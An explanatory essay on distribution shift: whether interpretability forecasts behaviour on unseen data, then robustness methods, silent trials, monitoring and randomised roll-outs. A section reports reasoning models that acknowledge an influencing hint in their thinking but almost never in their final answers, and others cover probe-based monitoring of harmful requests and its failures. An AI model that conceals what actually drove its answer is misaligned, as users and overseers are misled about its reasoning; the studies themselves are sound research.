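If an explanation captures how a model works, it should help predict what the model will do with inputs it has never seen. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string with n symbols. A network can learn to accept strings by either of two rules:

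- Counting: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the two rules were equally good on an i.i.d. test. They give different results on the string `())(`. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because closing brackets outnumber opening ones after three symbols.

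The team trained 270 small transformers, all of which got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. On strings like )( some followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Eighteen judged these strings by whether the first symbol was an opening bracket, although they couldn't have been relying on that for ordinary strings.

The researchers then tried to predict each network's behaviour using only ordinary strings. They searched the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each earlier symbol gets, for heads whose weights separated positions where closing brackets were ahead from positions where they weren't. A head counted if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

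Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The forecast missed 32% of the networks that followed the rule. The next table gives the AUC for ranking held-out networks using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Held-out networks chosen at random | Networks with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
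| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained in familiar ways, the number of layers and a few other settings predicted the rule almost perfectly, better than the networks' internals did. The internals were more informative only when the settings were new. That case matters more for transfer, but an AUC of 0.73 would still mean many wrong forecasts.

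In a second task, 79 larger networks learned to turn English statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front, even though "doesn't" comes first. The training sentences didn't show whether to move the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Heads that focused on the main verb were again a useful predictor, with an AUC of 0.76.

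Li and colleagues also removed the attention patterns to test whether they caused the behaviour they predicted. For the brackets, one kind of head did support the nesting rule. Another kind predicted rule-following equally well, but networks followed the rule better without its attention pattern. In the question task, removing the heads made almost no difference. An explanation can therefore forecast behaviour well without correctly describing the mechanism. A more worrying problem is that checking explanations on familiar data can miss effects that appear on new data. Removing all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effect on those strings was only weakly related to the effect on new ones (a correlation of 0.24).

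*The Objective Decides* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about causes. It examines 12 networks that learned to predict how a physical system changes, where the right answer depends on a quantity that stays constant, as energy does. A simple readout could recover that quantity perfectly from all 12, yet six failed under conditions unlike those in training. The researchers then tested whether each network used the quantity by replacing its value inside the network with one from another case and checking whether the prediction changed to match. The networks that used it were right every time under the new conditions, while those that relied on a shortcut were right 14% of the time.

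The correlation between this measure of use and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.97, but the networks fell into two distinct groups, and any measure that separates two such groups will have a correlation close to 1. The result still shows that finding the right information inside a model isn't enough reason to expect the model to transfer. Together with the bracket experiment, it also suggests that no single kind of internal evidence always gives the best forecast.

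In both studies the researchers knew in advance which rules the networks might have learned, and they could train many networks to find out which signs mattered. A hospital that has only one model and doesn't know what shortcut it learned has neither advantage. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that developers use what they learn about a model's internals to design difficult tests for that model, a more modest use in which a wrong forecast would only waste a test.

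### Do language models give their real reasons?

Language models can explain their answers in words, which would be the easiest kind of explanation to use. To test whether these explanations are true, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that someone favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation should mention it. Leaving the hint out matters for transfer because the hint may be missing or wrong when people use the model.

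*Lie to Me* (2026) examined models that write out their thinking before they answer. When given a hint, three of them usually acknowledged it in their thinking but rarely or never in their answers. The rates were 93.0% in thinking and 0% in answers for GPT-OSS-120B, 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A developer who can read the thinking would usually learn about the hint, but a user who sees only the answer rarely would.

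Even a model's thinking is an incomplete guide to what influenced its answer, and nobody yet knows exactly how incomplete. The study used two automatic methods to judge whether models had acknowledged a hint. The overall rate was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by the other. For hints about what someone wanted to hear, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Models acknowledged using these hints less often than hints that broke the rules, so the omissions are not random. Anyone who read only the stated reasons would underestimate how readily a model agrees with its user.

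### Explanations that fail to transfer

An explanation is derived from particular data, so it can fail under distribution shift like any other model. The best evidence concerns probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict things such as whether its answer is correct or whether a request is harmful. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that probes for correctness get worse on tasks they weren't trained on, especially those with long answers. A new probe trained on the new task works well, so the model's activity still contains the information. This is concept shift for the original probe, because the relationship between the model's activity and correctness has changed.

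Probes can perform much worse when the data changes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUC of only 0.63 on another. Describing the model's internal activity by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised this to 0.75, but brought no average gain in detecting harmful content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on monitoring its Gemini models, similarly reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and multi-turn conversations, both common in real use.

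Other explanations of language models have the same weakness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes cases where removing a circuit (a group of connected parts inside a model) suppresses a behaviour in the original test but not reliably elsewhere.

There are also successes. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a language model had mixed up who was supposed to do what in a text. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material, the probes still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, on all six models tested. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from text alone also responded to pictures of the same things. The researchers call this observation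 very preliminary.

A probe's ranking of cases can also transfer when its alarm threshold does not. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes that detect harmful requests in one model and applied them to later models built from it. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but directions 35 degrees apart still overlap by about 82%, and the probes ranked requests about as well as before. The alarm threshold did not carry over from one dataset to another, much as the Epic sepsis model needed different thresholds in Michigan and Georgia. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The paper recommends that users recalibrate such a probe on their own data, so they need labelled cases from the deployment distribution before they can rely on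 it.

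## What can be achieved without explanations?

Developers can make a model more reliable, or measure its reliability, without finding out which patterns it uses. Broader training data and trial runs at the place of use help considerably with ordinary drift. If a model changes the outcomes it predicts, a randomised roll-out can measure whether the model helps, but such trials are slow and can expose people to harm. None of the methods below dependably protects against an opponent.

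### Training across several environments

Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which hides how patterns vary from place to place. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can do well by relying on the landscape, but fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose, though, that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on pasture and 90% in another's. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that it won't hold everywhere.

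Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same relation to the answer in every environment. If Φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and R_e is the risk in environment e, the aim is

min over Φ and w of Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best choice for Φ in every environment e

In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty that grows when changing w would reduce the loss in some environment.

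Worst-group training, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) study in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead looks for the model that does best on the group where it does worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss(f_θ(x), y) | the case is in group g]

The earlier X-ray example shows how worst-group training and invariant training differ. In that example, the mark is right 95% of the time at the first hospital, and the shadow is right 85% of the time everywhere. Suppose there is a second training hospital, where the mark is right 90% of the time. Half of the patients at each hospital are ill, and each cue is wrong equally often for ill and healthy patients. Ordinary training favors the mark, and so does worst-group training if each hospital is a group, because the mark is more accurate than the shadow at both hospitals. Invariant training rejects the mark,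 because a marked image means a 95% chance of disease at one hospital and 90% at the other. If the mark were equally reliable at both, invariant training would keep it too.

Worst-group training would also keep the model from following the mark if the developer put patients with a misleading mark in their own group. A model that follows the mark gets everyone in that group wrong. But the developer has to know about the mark to define that group.

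Sagawa and colleagues grouped cases by a known shortcut in three tasks. The table compares ordinary training with worst-group training that they stopped early.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, worst-group training | Average, ordinary | Average, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | Background | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
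| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

Worst-group training worked only if early stopping or another limit kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can get every training case right, which leaves no group with a loss to reduce. Without such limits, worst-group training scored 41.1% on hair colour, the same as ordinary training.

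### Does it beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image collections for testing such methods. In one of them, PACS, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to recognise the same kinds of object in sketches. The study compared ordinary training with eight other methods under the same conditions, including 20 attempts each at finding good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best of the other methods, 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 65.5% for worst-group training.

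This doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues, because the groups in DomainBed were whole environments, such as all the cartoons, rather than cases where a known shortcut fails. Some methods also did worse because it was hard to choose their settings. One DomainBed task uses handwritten digits whose colour is a shortcut that changes between environments. When the researchers chose settings using data like the training data, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8%, about the same as ordinary training. When they used labelled cases from the test environment, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training, but a developer who had such cases could train on them instead.

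Newer methods have improved results slightly. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 86.4% on PACS for one of them, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which kept most of the network fixed, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation tied at 62.2%. Combining many models works better than ordinary training, according to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), but requires training all of them.

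Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods are only marginally better than ordinary training, but their results vary more than this suggests. On diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best specialised method scored 78.2% and ordinary training scored 69.9%. However, a method that came first in two of four comparisons on kitchen videos came last on the motors, so the video results would have been a poor guide to which method to use there. A model trained on data from the new conditions scored 99.9%.

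*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the mixed record. These methods suit shortcuts that are simple and change a lot between environments, such as the colour of a digit, but most DomainBed shifts are subtle and involve many features. The methods also need training environments that vary in the same way as the new one. Training environments can't show how people will react to a model nobody has used yet, or what an opponent will try next.

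### Broader data and larger models

Many developers now start from a model trained on a vast collection of web data. Such models do well on many tests of this kind without further training, according to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025). But, as with ImageNet-C, a model may score well on sketches only because its training data included sketches.

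Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They sorted about 200 million pictures from the web into natural images and "renditions", such as drawings and paintings, and found at least 16 million renditions. Removing near-copies of the test pictures, as earlier work had done, still left millions of other drawings in the training data. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation.

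Having similar pictures in the training data isn't enough. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely a model matched each test picture with its correct caption before any further training. This predicted final accuracy much better than whether the web collection contained a similar picture. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst-matched pictures and nearly perfect for the best-matched. Recent training methods did extremely well on pictures the model had already learned well, but all of them struggled on the rest. This suggests that much of the recent progress on DomainBed came from the starting model, although difficult pictures could be expected to stay difficult.

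For a hospital reading ordinary scans, coverage is as useful as generalisation, provided the training data cover its patients. The distinction matters for cases missing from the training data, where the evidence is mixed. Coverage alone can't easily explain why the best models did well on the artificial distortions of LAION-C and the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. But *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that the best large vision-language model it tested scored only 37.9% on questions designed to expose shortcuts.

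More data also doesn't solve the other two problems. No amount of data from before a model's launch can include people's reactions to it, and an opponent can search for whatever the data left out, as the program that beat KataGo did.

### Warning signs without answers

A system can also decline to answer when an input looks unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score and sets a threshold. The simplest version uses the model's own confidence, and raises an alarm if

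max over k of p_k(x) < t

where p_k(x) is the probability the model gives to answer k. Other versions measure how far the input lies from the training cases.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces many false alarms when such inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, out of 10,000 inputs it flags 80 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so about 14% of its alarms are correct.

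A model may also handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on one that looks entirely normal. For example, if a hospital stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care, a detector of unfamiliar inputs that sees only their admission records would miss the rise in risk. An opponent can also look for inputs that the detector accepts. Borji's noise pictures got past two common detectors.

In a related approach, developers estimate a model's accuracy on a batch of new cases without labels. One method is to set a confidence threshold using held-out cases. If the model gets 90% of those cases right, the developer chooses the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of them. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on 70% of the new cases, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Another method is to measure how often different models agree. If two models disagree on a third of the cases, at least one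 is wrong on each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least a sixth.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is correct, 0 means it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 means it is reversed. The last column shows how many of the ten methods scored above 0.7.

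| Dataset | What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
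| CheXpert | Only women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did well on artificial distortions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but much worse on many natural shifts. They were least reliable where a shortcut misleads the model about one group of people. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women, so models tend to be confident that a blond man isn't blond. Models that share a shortcut probably also agree on wrong answers. The exact figures for the last two rows are uncertain because each is based on only 30 models, and CelebA's test group has just 180 pictures.

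A high correlation helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show that an estimate of 70% is close to the truth. A hospital with only one model needs evidence that the estimate itself is accurate.

### Silent trials

Before anyone relies on a model, a hospital can run it on real patients' data and hide its output from clinicians. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues did this with 12 models at Stanford (*DEPLOYR*, 2023). Each model predicted whether a laboratory test, such as sodium or haemoglobin, would give an abnormal result. They had trained the models on records from 2015 to 2021. From 11 January to 15 February 2023, whenever a clinician ordered one of the tests, the software collected the patient's current data and stored a prediction.

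In the trial, which cost less than $300 in computing, all 12 models had a lower AUC than on the old records. The fall averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, whose AUC went from 0.79 to 0.71. Some of the smaller falls could be due to chance. Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes but don't separate their effects. Patients or care may have changed, some archived data may not have been available at the time of prediction, and the live system may have recorded the same information differently. The last two are faults in the data supply, which an explanation of the model might not reveal.

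A silent trial can't show feedback, because nobody acts on the predictions. In the earlier notation, it measures the model on the distribution that exists without the model, not on D(θ). A silent trial of the pneumonia model would have confirmed that few asthma patients die, since doctors would have kept sending them to intensive care. A silent trial can't reveal gaming either, because applicants have no reason to adapt to a model that isn't used for decisions.

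### Monitoring after launch

Once a model is in use, staff can compare its predictions with what happens. But as the septic shock example showed, a warning that prevents an illness then looks like a false alarm. The comparison could also mislead for the Stanford models, because their purpose is to discourage tests with predictable results. Suppose doctors order 1,000 tests, and the model is right about 98% of the 500 easy ones and 70% of the 500 hard ones, or 84% overall. If doctors use its predictions to cancel 400 of the easy tests, its measured accuracy falls to about 75% on the remaining 600, even though the model is no worse, because the cancelled tests leave no results to check.

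Corbin and colleagues' software can deal with this by hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. If it does so for a tenth of the orders, doctors will order those tests as they did before, and the model's accuracy on them will again be about 84%. If the output is more likely to be hidden for some patients than for others, analysts can correct for that with the same kind of weighting as for police patrols. Patients whose output is hidden go without the model's help, which is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the model saves lives.

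Many hospitals do far less than this. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) says that maintenance has by default relied on user complaints. It also recommends designing models for stability, preparing for announced changes such as new software, and tracking performance automatically. Each approach misses some problems. For example, staff can prepare for a renamed data field, but not for a slow change in the patients that nobody has noticed.

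*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 articles about 56 models that hospitals or patients were using. Only seven of the models (13%) had been updated since their introduction, and only 15 had been tested on outside data. Four of the updates were recalibrations, which adjust the predicted risks to match recent outcomes. The true share of updated models may be higher, since teams could have updated a model after publishing their article. Some models may also not have needed an update. But most hospitals evidently had no published plan for keeping a model accurate. Updating a model by retraining it on outcomes it has influenced may also fail to produce a good model.

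### Randomised roll-outs

A randomised roll-out, such as the cluster-randomised trial described earlier, directly measures what using the model does:

effect = E[outcome | model in use] − E[outcome | model not in use]

Comparing outcomes with and without the model captures feedback that a silent trial misses, because outcomes with the model in use reflect how doctors respond to it. The comparison doesn't depend on a theory of how the model works or on whether its predictions still look accurate.

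The main drawback of randomised trials is the number of patients they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4% to 3.5%, a trial needs about 23,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomises whole hospitals instead of individual patients. The average result could easily hide harm to a small group, such as asthma patients. If that harm were large enough to notice, the trial would have detected it through deaths that a doctor could have prevented by reading the model. Saelmans and colleagues found no randomised trials of how the models in their review affected care under ordinary working conditions.

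A trial also measures only the reactions that occur while it runs. The fraudster who studied a digital lender for months might have looked like an ordinary borrower throughout a short trial. Developers can hire people or train a program to attack a model, and adversarial training can then protect against the attacks found. But the defended Go programs still lost to new attackers.

The table compares what each method can do in the three settings.

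| Method | Conditions drift | The model changes outcomes | An opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training across environments | Helps if the environments vary in the right way | Can't anticipate reactions | Covers only known tactics |
| Broader data, larger models | Often helps a lot | Can't anticipate reactions | Leaves gaps to exploit |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Finds strange inputs, not changed answers | Misses changes that leave inputs the same | Opponents can evade it |
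| Estimating accuracy without labels | Good for distortions, poor for shortcuts | Misses changed outcomes | Confident errors mislead it |
| Monitoring outcomes | Works if answers arrive in time | Misleads unless some outputs stay hidden | Detects harm after the fact |
| Silent trial | Tests current conditions | Can't show feedback | Can't show adaptation |
| Randomised roll-out | Tests conditions during the trial | Measures the effect | Shows only early reactions |
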